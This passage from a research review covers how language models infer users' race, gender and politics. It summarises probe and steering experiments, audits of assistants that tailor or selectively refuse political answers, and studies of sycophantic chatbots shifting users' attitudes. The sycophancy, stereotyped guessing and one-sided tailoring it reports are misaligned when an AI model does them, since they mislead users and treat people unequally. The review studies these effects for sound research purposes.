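Audits of answers can't show whether a model has formed a picture of the user, but a probe of its activations may. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, and these are its activations. For each group $g$, a linear probe calculates a score

$$s_g=w_g\cdot h+b_g$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w_g$ is a list of weights (one for each activation) and $b_g$ is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and predicts the group with the highest score. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on examples where they already know the right answer.

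Neplenbroek and colleagues, whose scripted conversations about food and hobbies were described earlier, trained their probes on introductions in which a user either stated a trait or gave no information about it. After each introduction they added a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" and recorded the activations at the end of it. The probes soon identified every introduction correctly, including those with no information. This was an easy test because the introductions stated the trait explicitly, but it shows that the models represent what users say about themselves in a form that a simple formula can detect.

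The harder test used conversations in which the user never stated the trait. After conversations about foods, drinks and hobbies stereotypically associated with Asian people, the probe classified Gemma 2's user as Asian 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 7.4 percent after neutral conversations. Similar conversations had a much smaller effect in Llama 3.1, where the rate rose from zero to 24.6 percent.

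The models also differed in how often such topics overrode a stated identity. When White users discussed topics associated with another group, Gemma's probe predicted that group more often than the user's stated group. Topics overrode stated identities less often in Llama, but its probe still predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6 percent of cases for some combinations of gender and topic.

Asking the models directly rarely revealed these inferences. In reply to a question such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group no more than 2 percent of the time when users hadn't stated a race. But when a user asked for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", after a conversation about stereotypically Asian topics, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. In the dialect study of OLMo, Tonneau and colleagues found no sign that the model had inferred the user's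 race, but they had looked for it by asking. A probe might have found an inference that the model's answers did not reveal.

A probe may detect a guess that the method itself prompted, because the added sentence about the user's gender or race directs the model to a trait it might otherwise have ignored. Reading a trait from the activations also doesn't prove that the model uses it when it answers. The story about the festival is better evidence that it does, although the request almost required a guess.

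Researchers can test whether a model's picture of the user affects its answers by changing that picture. Neplenbroek and colleagues did this with a method called steering. They multiplied the weights the probe had learned for a group by a chosen factor and added the result to the model's activations while it wrote. When they steered toward the identity the user had stated, the models mentioned that identity more often in their answers. Even after a conversation full of contrary stereotypes, the stated group became the most likely one in the model's picture of the user in more than 77 percent of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. When the factor was too large, the answers were garbled and consisted only of the group's name.

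Steering worked when the developer already knew what to correct the model's guess to, but not when users had said nothing about themselves. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried pushing the models toward the "no information" state, which correctly describes a new user. The models then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often in answers to requests such as the one for a festival story. Perhaps adding a fixed list of numbers can't return a model to that state, because the conversation still contains the topics that prompted the guess.

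## What a user's first messages change

The audits so far gave the model a label or biography for the user, or hinted at the user's identity with a name or dialect. People often reveal their politics more casually, by chatting about what they think. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, the political scientist Joan Timoneda tested what happens when a user does this before asking a political question.

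Each conversation follows a script. In the abortion script, the user types "Hi chat", mentions an upcoming election, gives their view in three messages, sums it up in a fourth and thanks the assistant. Then they ask "So should abortion be legal?" and, whatever the answer, press twice for a more direct one. The strongly conservative user calls abortion murder and wants it banned with no exceptions, while the strongly liberal user wants it "legal, full stop". Two other users are moderate and one is undecided. A sixth version has no persona and opens with the question.

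Timoneda preregistered the systems, the scripts and the main comparisons before collecting the data. The six systems were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and Google's Gemma 4. The other topics were Catalan independence, climate change, whether Nazism was evil, and pineapple on pizza, a control with nothing at stake. Timoneda ran each combination of system, topic and user 50 times, for a total of 7,500 conversations.

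### Why refusals count

Two of the six models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also judged the answers. They counted an answer as a refusal if it took no position, and scored the rest from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

This definition of refusal is broad. "I think both sides have real merit" counts as a position because the assistant presents it as its own view. A long survey of the arguments counts as a refusal if it attributes every view to somebody else, although it may be the most useful thing to give a new user. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't mean that a system is unhelpful. It matters more whether the rate depends on who is asking.

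An audit can hide such a difference if it drops refusals or scores them as 5, which treats declining to answer as a centrist view. Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives ask an assistant the abortion question. It refuses 80 people in each group, and its answers score 9 for the other 20 liberals and 1 for the other 20 conservatives. With refusals scored as 5, the two groups average 5.8 and 4.2, which looks like a mild tilt. Now suppose another assistant refuses every liberal and half of the conservatives, and gives the remaining conservatives a balanced verdict that scores 5. Both groups average 5, even though only conservatives get a verdict.

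### Abortion

GPT-5.5 was the only system that usually took a position, refusing 7 percent of the time. Its average answer ranged from 8.40 for strong liberals to 4.82 for strong conservatives, and was 6.79 with no persona. Strong liberals typically got the answer that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases. Strong conservatives got a mix of permissive, balanced and restrictive answers, which averaged to a compromise position.

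The other five systems refused at least three-quarters of the time. The table shows how far each system's answers moved toward the user's side with each step along the five-level scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal:

| System | Answers refused | Shift per step, leaving out refusals | Shift per step, scoring refusals as 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 | 0.36 |
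| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | no answers | 0.00 |

When DeepSeek took a position, it followed the user's politics more closely than any other system, averaging 0.09 for strong conservatives and 8.21 for strong liberals. It looks less responsive than GPT-5.5 if its refusals are scored as 5. Grok gave even strong liberals a somewhat restrictive answer, with averages from 0.07 to 4.05, while Mistral gave even strong conservatives a permissive one, with averages from 6.65 to 8.35.

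Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strong conservatives (48 of 139) but refused to take one in 97 percent of its answers to everyone else. This difference almost disappears when refusals count as centrist answers. It isn't clear that the conservatives were better off, since some got a permissive verdict and others a restrictive one, and a survey of the different views might have served them better. But Claude gave them verdicts that other users rarely got because of the opinion they had expressed.

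One possible reason is that the script has the strongly conservative user rule out all exceptions to an abortion ban. In reply, Claude always argued for some, such as ectopic pregnancy or rape. A ban that covers medical emergencies may give a model something definite to disagree with, which "legal, full stop" does not, though the study didn't test this explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they aim for political neutrality, but their published rules don't cover cases where the system has inferred a user's politics.

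The shifts for systems that often refused are based on few answers. Claude's is based on 65, most of them given to one kind of user. Timoneda therefore recalculated the shifts, giving each refusal the extreme score that would most weaken the pattern. On abortion, only GPT-5.5's shift held up, at 0.32 per step. This test is very harsh because it counts a refusal to answer a liberal as a call for a total ban. Under a milder test, every shift on abortion held up except Claude's.

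A system that refused to answer the question may still have expressed opinions in its earlier replies. In an analysis that was not preregistered, the judges also scored the replies to the four messages in which users gave their views. DeepSeek's replies to the last of these messages averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals, and Mistral's averaged 3.65 and 8.26. Even Gemma leaned toward strong liberals in its first three replies, before returning to the middle.

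The assistants did not always respond to Catalan independence as they had to abortion. Claude refused 96 percent of the time, whatever the user's view. DeepSeek refused only 35 percent of the time, and its answers again closely matched users' views. Grok leaned toward Spanish unity with everyone, and it refused supporters of independence more often than opponents of it.

Results can also change from one version of a system to the next. Timoneda ran the abortion scripts on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before the main study. When Grok 3 took a position, it followed both liberals and conservatives, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 still followed conservatives, but its averages for strong liberals were between 3.9 and 4.7. With refusals scored as 5, the two versions averaged 5.10 and 4.72 overall, so an audit that reported only the overall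 average would have shown little change. This comparison was not preregistered and relied on one judge, and it can't show whether Grok's developer, xAI, intended the change.

### Climate change, Nazism and pizza

On climate change, a score of 10 means the assistant described warming as mainly human-caused and a serious threat. GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral scored close to 10 for all users, with a gap of less than 0.2 between strong skeptics and users who strongly accepted the evidence.

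Grok scored 9.64 with no persona and 6.78 for strong skeptics. Roughly a quarter of its answers to skeptics agreed with them outright, calling the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. But Grok also averaged only 8.35 for users who strongly accepted the evidence. Telling users what they want to hear can't explain why this group got a weaker statement of the science than Grok gave with no persona, so something else about the longer conversation must have lowered the score.

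Gemma stated the scientific consensus in only 52 to 58 percent of its answers to skeptics, compared with at least 96 percent of its answers to everyone else. When it took a position, it nearly always stated the consensus, so an audit that left out refusals would have missed most of the difference.

All six systems condemned Nazism as strongly to a user who sympathized with the Nazis as to one who was neutral. On pizza, all six followed the user's taste. Gemma, which had refused to answer about abortion all 900 times, gave answers about pineapple that differed by more than seven points on the ten-point scale between users who hated it and users who loved it.

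Timoneda concludes that restraint on politics is a policy rather than a missing ability. The pizza results show that every system can adjust its answers to the user, but not that anyone decided on each pattern of restraint, since training can produce patterns that a developer never planned. Following the user is also more reasonable on pizza than on abortion. A person's taste is a good reason to advise them to leave off pineapple, but their dislike of abortion doesn't settle whether it should be legal.

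### From one opinion to a whole ideology

After the political question, the user asked the system to place them on a scale from 0 (conservative) to 10 (liberal), preferably with only a number. The scores rose steadily as the scripted views became more liberal. Based only on opinions about abortion, Gemma, Grok and DeepSeek placed the strongly conservative user between 0.00 and 0.08. Claude and Mistral gave more cautious scores of 3.83 and 3.10.

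Timoneda treats these placements as correct, but there is nothing to check them against, because the scripted user has views only on abortion. Many real people who want to ban abortion also want higher taxes or stricter gun laws, and a system that puts them at 0 misclassifies them. Grundy similarly inferred "liberal" from "jewish", although an opinion on abortion is probably better evidence of someone's politics than their religion.

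The systems also differed in how often they guessed. Grok gave a number in 248 of the 250 abortion conversations that had a persona, while GPT-5.5 gave one in only 73, and in 4 of 250 on climate change. Yet GPT-5.5's answers on abortion clearly depended on the user, so a system that doesn't state a guess may still adjust its answers.

The abortion conversations also tested whether a system would use such a guess on a subject the user had never raised. At the end, the user asked whether people should "just have free access to guns". Only Grok's answers varied with the user's view of abortion, moving by 0.27 points per step, or about one point between strong conservatives and strong liberals. Gemma again refused every time.

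The result for Grok is fragile because it loses statistical significance when Claude is the only judge. The two judges also agreed much less about guns than about any other topic, with a correlation of 0.40 between their scores, compared with 0.92 across all topics. Perhaps this is because "no" to "free access" could mean support for anything from background checks to a ban.

The evidence against carry-over is stronger for GPT-5.5, whose estimate was precise and close to zero. The gun question also came right after the request to place the user on the scale, so in many conversations the system had just put a number on the user's politics, and that guess had a good chance to affect the next answer. DeepSeek's estimate was so imprecise that its effect could be as large as Grok's. In Grundy's terms, most of these systems would take the second step, inferring a general outlook, when asked, but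 they did not visibly take the third, changing their answer on guns.

### Why the questionnaires looked so lopsided

GPT-5.5's answers on abortion moved about equally in both directions. Compared with its answers to users with no persona, they moved up 1.61 points for strong liberals and down 1.97 for strong conservatives. By contrast, when Törnberg and Schimmel gave models political questionnaires, the shift toward Republicans was eight times the shift toward Democrats.

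Measurement probably explains part of the difference. The models in the questionnaire study had little room to move closer to Democrats, and the study's distance measure could miss a move further left. Timoneda's scale can register such a move because it runs to "legal in all cases". But the room to move in each direction is still unequal on this scale. Relative to the room available, GPT-5.5 accommodated strong liberals more than strong conservatives, moving half of the way from its default to the top of the scale for liberals but only 29 percent of the way to the bottom for conservatives.

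The studies also differed in how users signalled their politics. The questionnaire study used a label, which the models could take as an instruction. Timoneda's users named no party or ideology, but gave an opinion on the question itself and then asked for a direct answer. Fu and colleagues found that models that respond strongly to an identity tend to respond weakly to an opinion, so studies that use different signals could easily rank the same models differently.

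This comparison covers one subject, abortion, and in effect one system, whereas the questionnaires covered hundreds of subjects and forced the models to pick an answer. Claude, DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemma always refused to take a position when there was no persona, so they have no default to measure shifts from. Grok took a position so rarely that its default of 5.00 is based on a handful of answers. Measured from that default, Grok moved almost five points toward strong conservatives and about one point away from strong liberals, which is more lopsided than anything in the questionnaires.

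Even for GPT-5.5, the two shifts are only roughly comparable. The default of 6.79 comes from first answers alone, while the averages for liberals and conservatives also include answers given under pressure. A better comparison would use the same model and questions, with a party label in some conversations and a few messages of opinion in others.

### What scripts and model judges leave out

Every strongly conservative user in the abortion conversations sent identical messages. Fifty runs therefore measure how much a model's answers to one script vary, but not how much they would vary across fifty conservatives. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to that script. A conservative who wrote about adoption or fetal pain, or who never used the word "murder", might get a different result.

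The scripts differ in tone as well as politics, so tone may explain some of the difference in treatment. The strongly liberal user talks about healthcare and who should make the decision, while the strongly conservative user accuses women of aborting children "like it's nothing".

The scripted users also send the same next message whatever the assistant writes, and they thank it for its thoughts even if it disagreed with them. Real users can object, change their minds or leave. They also tend to reveal less, and more slowly, than someone who states the same opinion four times in a row. Timoneda reached the commercial models through the interface for programmers, so the results may not match those of apps such as ChatGPT, which add their own instructions and memory.

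The two judge models classified 94 percent of the answers the same way, and most of the main findings hold with either judge alone, but both judges can still be wrong when they agree. They saw each answer without the conversation around it, which caused an obvious mistake on Nazism. When asked for a straight answer on whether Nazism was evil, some systems replied only "Yes". One judge often scored this reply as neutral and the other as a defense of Nazism, which made Gemma and Grok seem to soften under pressure. The apparent softening disappeared after Timoneda rescored the one-word answers by rule.

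The only check of the judges against human scoring used 700 answers about abortion from an earlier GPT model, which Timoneda had scored by hand. The judges excluded 555 of them, nearly all as refusals, but Timoneda had found a slight permissive lean in 37 percent of those, which a user might notice too. On the other 145 answers, 78 percent of the judges' scores were within a point of Timoneda's. However, the earlier model never argued for restricting abortion, so no human has checked the judges on the conservative half of the scale, and the claims about how systems treat conservatives depend heavily on that half.

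### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real people's chats instead of scripted ones. For two weeks, 38 American college students asked a study chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini the questions they would normally ask an assistant. They sent an average of 90 messages each, on topics such as coursework, budgeting and travel. Seventeen were liberal, ten moderate and eleven conservative.

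The researchers then placed each student's history before new requests. Some of these were for advice on personal conflicts, such as whether the user was wrong to leave a friend stranded at an airport and sleep at a hotel. The conflicts all came from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user was wrong. Without a history, the share of sycophantic answers ranged from 30 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini.

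The effect of adding information about the user depended on its form. Adding the full chat history raised the rate by 12 percentage points for Gemini and 2 for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding a short profile that a model had written from that history raised it by 45 points for Gemini and 33 for Claude. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than what the model knows about the user. For Llama 4 Scout, the full history raised the rate by 25 points and the profile did not change it significantly. Neither had a significant effect on GPT-5.1.

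Some models also became more agreeable when the researchers added a similar amount of text from computer-generated chats unrelated to the user. The agreement rate rose by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. A model that agrees more after a long conversation therefore may not have inferred anything about the person. Timoneda's comparisons with the no-persona condition have the same problem, because the conversation in that condition was seven messages shorter. Comparing liberal and conservative users with each other avoids this problem.

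Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each wrote a paragraph guessing each student's political views, and the student rated it. Students found the guess at least somewhat accurate in 71 percent of cases for GPT-4.1 Mini and 45 percent for Claude. The models declined to guess at politics far more often than at personality, probably because the chats revealed less about politics. The ratings are a fairly weak measure of accuracy because a vague paragraph can seem right to many people. Asking students to rate how well a paragraph written about someone else fits their own views would show how much of the apparent accuracy is real.

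The students also read short policy explanations on ten subjects, including abortion, taxes and immigration. For each subject, the model wrote one explanation with the student's chat history and one without it, and the student rated how similar each was to their own views on a four-point scale. Using the history made no significant difference by itself. But when the model had guessed a student's politics well, the student rated explanations written with the history as closer to their views. These ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 points higher for GPT-4.1 Mini when the guess was "very accurate" than when the model offered no guess.

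This fits the idea that a model has to infer someone's views before it can mirror them. But the accuracy of the guess was not randomly assigned. A student whose politics are easy to guess has probably talked about politics more, so the model may have been following stated opinions rather than inferring them. Some people also give high ratings to everything, including both the guess and the explanations. The regression, as Jain and colleagues describe it, includes a student's accuracy rating only through its effect when the history is present, so generous raters could produce some of the apparent link even if the history had changed nothing.

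Students gave the two explanations different ratings in 48 percent of the pairs. The model may have tailored fewer of its answers than that, since two explanations written without any history might also propose different policies. Jain and colleagues note that some students saw a difference even when the model could not describe their politics, and that the model's inconsistency might explain this.

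### ChatGPT's memory

Unlike these two studies, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) tested the memory of a commercial app, using new ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o. The researchers created one user with views typical of Republican voters and another with views typical of Democratic voters on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programs. They gave ChatGPT these views, without naming a party, either as custom instructions or through conversations that it stored in memory. A third, neutral user gave it no information.

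They then asked eight questions in separate chats. The open-ended ones produced the most striking differences. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT told the Republican user with custom instructions to secure the border, and the Democratic one to invest in clean energy and make voter registration automatic. Neither user had mentioned immigration, energy or voting. ChatGPT's suggestions to the Republican user for improving the world included church programs. Answers about recent science and the effects of climate change were much more similar across users.

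This looks like the carry-over that Timoneda mostly did not find, but both results could be right. Four opinions that point the same way are better evidence of a general outlook than an opinion on one subject. Unlike a question about guns, a request for three ideas also lets the model choose the subjects. The difference between the systems matters too.

But the evidence is weak, because Karadal and Keküllüoğlu tested only two partisan users and collected a single answer to most questions for each version of each user, so they can't tell how much the answers would have varied by chance. They measured similarity by dividing the number of different words that two answers share by the number that appear in either. If each answer uses 100 different words and they share 50, the score is 50 out of 150, or 0.33. The Democratic user's answers were more similar to the neutral user's (0.31 and 0.32)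 than the Republican user's were (0.25 and 0.26), which the researchers take as a sign that ChatGPT's default leans left. But the Republican user's two sets of answers, one from memory and one from custom instructions, scored 0.23 with each other, slightly lower than the 0.24 between Republican and Democratic answers. So either the score is too crude to detect political tailoring or chance strongly affected the wording.

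ChatGPT also stored some opinions more readily than others. It saved the Democratic user's support for diversity programs after one message, but argued against the Republican user's opposition to them for 20 messages and saved it only when told "Remember that I oppose DEI programs." Each user had only one account, so the difference could be an accident of timing or wording. For example, ChatGPT did not save a user's support for gun rights after 11 messages about it, but saved it at once when the user repeated it after a discussion of abortion.

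## Whether tailoring makes the guess come true

Suppose an assistant guesses that a new user supports Party A and tailors its answers to that guess. A month later, the guess may look more accurate for either of two reasons. The user may still prefer another party but not have objected to the tailored answers, so the system's record shows a month of apparent agreement. Or a month of arguments for Party A may have persuaded the user to support it. Both are self-fulfilling tailoring, but they call for different remedies. If only the record has changed, the developer can interpret the user's behavior more carefully, or the user can correct the record. If the user's views have changed, the record contains no error to correct.

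### How silence turns into agreement

An invented example shows how the record can go wrong. An assistant guesses that a user supports A, which has a 60 percent chance of being right given the base rate in the invented district. It writes for a supporter of A and records whether the user accepts the answer or objects. Silence counts as acceptance, because people often don't bother to argue with a chatbot. Suppose A's supporters accept a tailored answer 90 percent of the time and everyone else accepts it 70 percent.

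An acceptance is then weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. After five acceptances in a row, the odds that the guess is right are

$$1.5\times\left(\frac{0.9}{0.7}\right)^5\approx5.3$$

or 84 percent. A system that treats each acceptance as doubling the odds gets 1.5 × 2⁵ = 48, or 98 percent.

Of 1,000 such users, 600 support A, and about 354 of them accept all five answers, as do 67 of the other 400. The guess is wrong for 67 of these 421 users, while the overconfident system's estimate implies about nine errors. If the threshold for tailoring were 90 percent, the system would keep tailoring for all 421 users when it should have stopped.

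An objection is much stronger evidence than an acceptance. A's supporters object 10 percent of the time and other users 30 percent, so one objection divides the odds that a user supports A by three, which more than cancels four acceptances. A system that doubles the odds after an acceptance and halves them after an objection wrongly gives the two equal weight. In ten answers, a typical user who doesn't support A accepts seven and objects to three. The correct probability that this user supports A is 24 percent, but the system would put it at 96 percent. The error grows with more conversation, because even users who don't support A accept more often than they object.

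Even 84 percent may be too high after five acceptances. That figure is right only if each acceptance is independent evidence, and some people never object to anything. In the extreme case, where every user either always objects or never does, five acceptances are no more evidence than one, and the probability is 66 percent. Counting them separately is the same double counting as with the rural postcode and the well.

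The error can also spread to new users. Of the 1,000 users, 820 accept the first tailored answer. If the developer retrains the system and counts each acceptance as support for A, the base rate appears to be 82 percent instead of 60. The guess about the next user in the invented district was too weak to justify tailoring, but it now passes the 75 percent threshold, even though nobody there has changed their mind.

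The real acceptance rates could be quite different. Most of the audits described earlier can't supply them because the users were scripted.

### Feedback loops in recommender systems

Researchers had already simulated such loops in recommender systems. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) created communities of 100 imaginary users whose tastes never changed. At each step, every user chose one item, based on how much it appealed to them and how high the system had ranked it. A user would choose the tenth-ranked item over the first only if it appealed to them more than six times as much.

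Some recommenders in the simulation trained once, while others retrained at every step on all users' choices so far. After a single round of training, similar users' choices overlapped slightly more than they would have with ideal recommendations, but the difference soon faded. With repeated retraining, the overlap kept growing beyond the ideal level, and users were no better off. Users who got less from the system than they could have also tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbor's.

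The users looked more alike in the data than they were, because the data reflected both their tastes and the recommender's influence. Testing on the same data may not reveal the problem, because, as Chaney and colleagues note, such a test favors recommenders similar to the one that produced the data. An assistant that had written for supporters of A would likewise do well in a test that counted its own users' acceptances as support for A. In a preliminary trial, reweighting the data to account for the recommender's influence made users better off and their choices less uniform.

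The simulated users had to choose something at every step, so they could not complain or leave. The results therefore don't show how quickly objections from real users would break the loop.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied the other possibility by assuming that users' interests do change. In their simulation, a click could raise a user's interest in an item by up to 0.01, and ignoring the item would then lower it by the same amount. The chance of a click was

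$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu}}$$

where $\mu$ is the user's current interest. A user with an interest of 0 clicks half the time. After a hundred more clicks than refusals, at the largest step, $\mu$ is 1 and the user clicks 73 percent of the time, which makes further increases more likely.

They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, repeatedly showing someone the same item drives their interest to one extreme or the other. The recommender affects only how fast this happens. Interest reached an extreme fastest when the recommender knew the user's interests exactly, more slowly when it had to learn them from clicks, and slowest when it made random suggestions. If political views worked this way, better guesses would make the problem worse. But the model assumes that exposure changes interest, and that assumption has to be tested in experiments with people.

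### Evidence chosen to fit

An agreeable assistant can mislead even a careful user if it selects evidence to fit the user's beliefs. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) model this mathematically, with $h^*$ as the user's hypothesis and $d$ as a piece of evidence. A sycophantic assistant draws its examples from $p(d\mid h^*)$, the evidence one would expect if the user were right, instead of from the true distribution of evidence. A user who treats the examples as a fair sample becomes more confident in $h^*$ without getting closer to the truth.

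For example, someone trying to discover a hidden rule for number sequences might believe that the numbers must be even, when they only have to increase. If an assistant offers 2, 4, 6 and then 10, 12, 14, both sequences fit the real rule but neither can reveal the mistake, whereas 3, 8, 11 would. In an experiment with a task of this kind, the confidence of 105 people who used an ordinary GPT model rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds, though part of that rise may reflect practice.

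Here the user counts examples as evidence about the world without allowing for how the assistant chose them. The system in the invented loop made a similar mistake when it counted acceptances as evidence about the user and ignored how often people accept anything.

Political arguments can have the same effect. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The three experiments included 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Attitudes changed mainly because the chatbots presented one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. An assistant that stopped flattering users but still gave them one-sided facts could therefore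 still shift their attitudes.

People also regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Users' objections are therefore a poor safeguard when an assistant guesses their politics correctly, because they are least likely to notice a slant that suits them. However, these chatbots were deliberately made agreeable or disagreeable. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) summarizes the experiments as finding that standard models had no effect on political attitudes.

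### Right and wrong guesses in a search task

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked Americans to state a position on universal health care, funding for sanctuary cities or student debt, then research the topic and write a short essay. In one experiment with 115 people, some used an ordinary search engine and others used a chatbot built on GPT-4. Both tools drew on the same balanced set of articles.

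For each person, the researchers took the share of queries that sought support for the person's own view and subtracted the share that sought support for the opposing view. The difference averaged 1.5 percentage points with the search engine and about 15 to 16 with the chatbot. When participants later read one article from each side, the chatbot users also showed a stronger preference for the article that agreed with them. But their stated attitudes didn't change, and their essays were no more one-sided than those of the search engine users. So even a chatbot that has made no guess about the user may encourage people to ask questions that reveal and support their views.

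Another experiment slanted the chatbot toward or against the participant's stated position. In effect, this compared what happens after a right guess and after a wrong one:

| Average result | Chatbot slanted toward the user's view | Balanced chatbot | Chatbot slanted against the user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries seeking support for own view, minus those for the other side | 43 points | 16 points | 12 points |
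| Essay sentences supporting own view, minus those opposing it | 52 points | 35 points | 16 points |
| Attitude shift toward own side (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The effect on attitudes was small, with a difference of 0.39 standard deviations between the agreeable and balanced chatbots, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). The effect on queries was much larger, at about one standard deviation. A system that inferred users' views from their questions would therefore become considerably more confident in its guesses about people whose opinions had barely changed, based partly on questions its own answers had prompted.

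This happened only when the slant matched the user's view. People who got the opposing slant kept asking questions that favored their own side, about as often as people with the balanced chatbot did. An assistant that had guessed wrong could have detected the mistake from those questions, but not if it checked only for complaints. People who got the opposing slant also noticed it, while those whose chatbot agreed with them rated it hardly more biased than the balanced one.

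The experiment has two limitations. The 75 people in the balanced group came from the earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people between that group and the slanted ones. Each session also lasted only about 20 minutes.

### When the wrong slant persuades

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* that chatbots influenced people much more when their slant opposed the person's party than when it matched. They randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The chatbots did not tailor their answers to the user, but because assignment was random, many people got the answers that an assistant would have written for the other party.

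One task covered obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. About four in five participants began by asking what the subject was, a question that gives no indication of their politics. When Democrats discussed a conservative cause with the conservative chatbot, their odds of a more conservative change in opinion were about 2.7 times those of Democrats who used the neutral one (regression coefficient 0.98). Republicans who used the liberal chatbot became less supportive of conservative causes (coefficient −0.79).

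The coefficients were larger when the conservative chatbot discussed causes that liberals usually support, at 1.44 for Democrats and 1.42 for Republicans. These figures partly reflect the comparison group, because the neutral chatbot moved both parties to the left on those causes.

In the other task, participants divided a city budget among four services, discussed their plan with the chatbot and then revised it. Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points and raised funding for veterans by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal chatbot raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

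A chatbot that matched the user's party often had little effect, perhaps because people who already agreed with it could not shift much further in its direction. It did not significantly change Republicans' opinions of conservative causes or Democrats' opinions of liberal ones, although the liberal chatbot did make Democrats less favorable to conservative causes.

The opposing slant had a much larger effect here than in the search experiment, perhaps because most Americans already have an opinion on health care but few have one on covenant marriage. If so, a wrong guess about a user's politics is most likely to come true when the user has no settled view on the subject. A Democrat whom an assistant takes for a Republican might well resist its answer on abortion but accept its answer on a local zoning rule. The experiment can't show whether such a change would last. The slant was also probably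 stronger than ordinary tailoring, because the researchers had told the chatbots outright which side to favor.

### Why agreeable advice may not polarize

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the strongest evidence against the idea that agreeable assistants push people further toward their initial views. They gave each of 1,500 people ten decision problems, chosen at random from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Each person first said which way they leaned. Some then decided alone, some talked with an ordinary model, and others with a model told to be more sycophantic.

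The ordinary model was agreeable, offering 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than their counterparts who decided without AI. This depolarizing effect was statistically significant in 10 of the 30 problems, and the opposite effect was significant in only one. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82 percent expected the model to push people apart.

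This is probably because even lopsided advice included considerations people had missed. On problems with a correct answer, talking with the model improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic model brought people together less, but it did not push them measurably further apart than they would have been with no advice.

These findings don't contradict those of Rathje and colleagues if an answer's effect depends on how much of the other side it leaves out. An answer with five arguments for the user's view and three against may moderate someone who had thought of none of the three, but one with only the five supporting arguments probably won't. The commentaries Fu and colleagues collected suggest that models sometimes give answers with no opposing arguments on political subjects.

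The two studies' findings about what users want also seem to conflict. In one, people preferred a sycophantic chatbot to one that challenged their beliefs, but in the other, participants found the extra-sycophantic adviser less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Perhaps most people like a mildly agreeable assistant but lose interest when it is too agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their ordinary model with 54 others and found its level of sycophancy about average, which suggests that their main result isn't limited to an unusually balanced assistant. However, most of the problems they used came from economics, where people may be less attached to their first answer than they are on abortion.

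### How much knowing the person adds

Many people fear that an assistant could use what it knows about someone's politics to persuade them more effectively. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models tried to persuade people of a position chosen in advance. Some had information about the user, including their attitude to the issue and their reasons for it, and in some versions their age, gender, ideology and party.

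Personalization made the models slightly more persuasive, by an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method of personalizing added more than a point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Each additional factual claim was associated with 0.30 points of persuasion, so the average gain from personalization was about the same as the gain associated with one or two more claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

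The models had true information that users had provided. A guess from a name or a first message would be less accurate and should help even less, so tailoring arguments to each person is probably not the main danger. But the experiment did not test what happens when a guess determines which side the assistant takes. Knowing that a user is a rural conservative makes a model's case for a fuel tax only slightly more persuasive. An assistant that argues against the tax because it has guessed this about the user may still have a considerable effect, since the facts in a one-sided case persuade people of all kinds.

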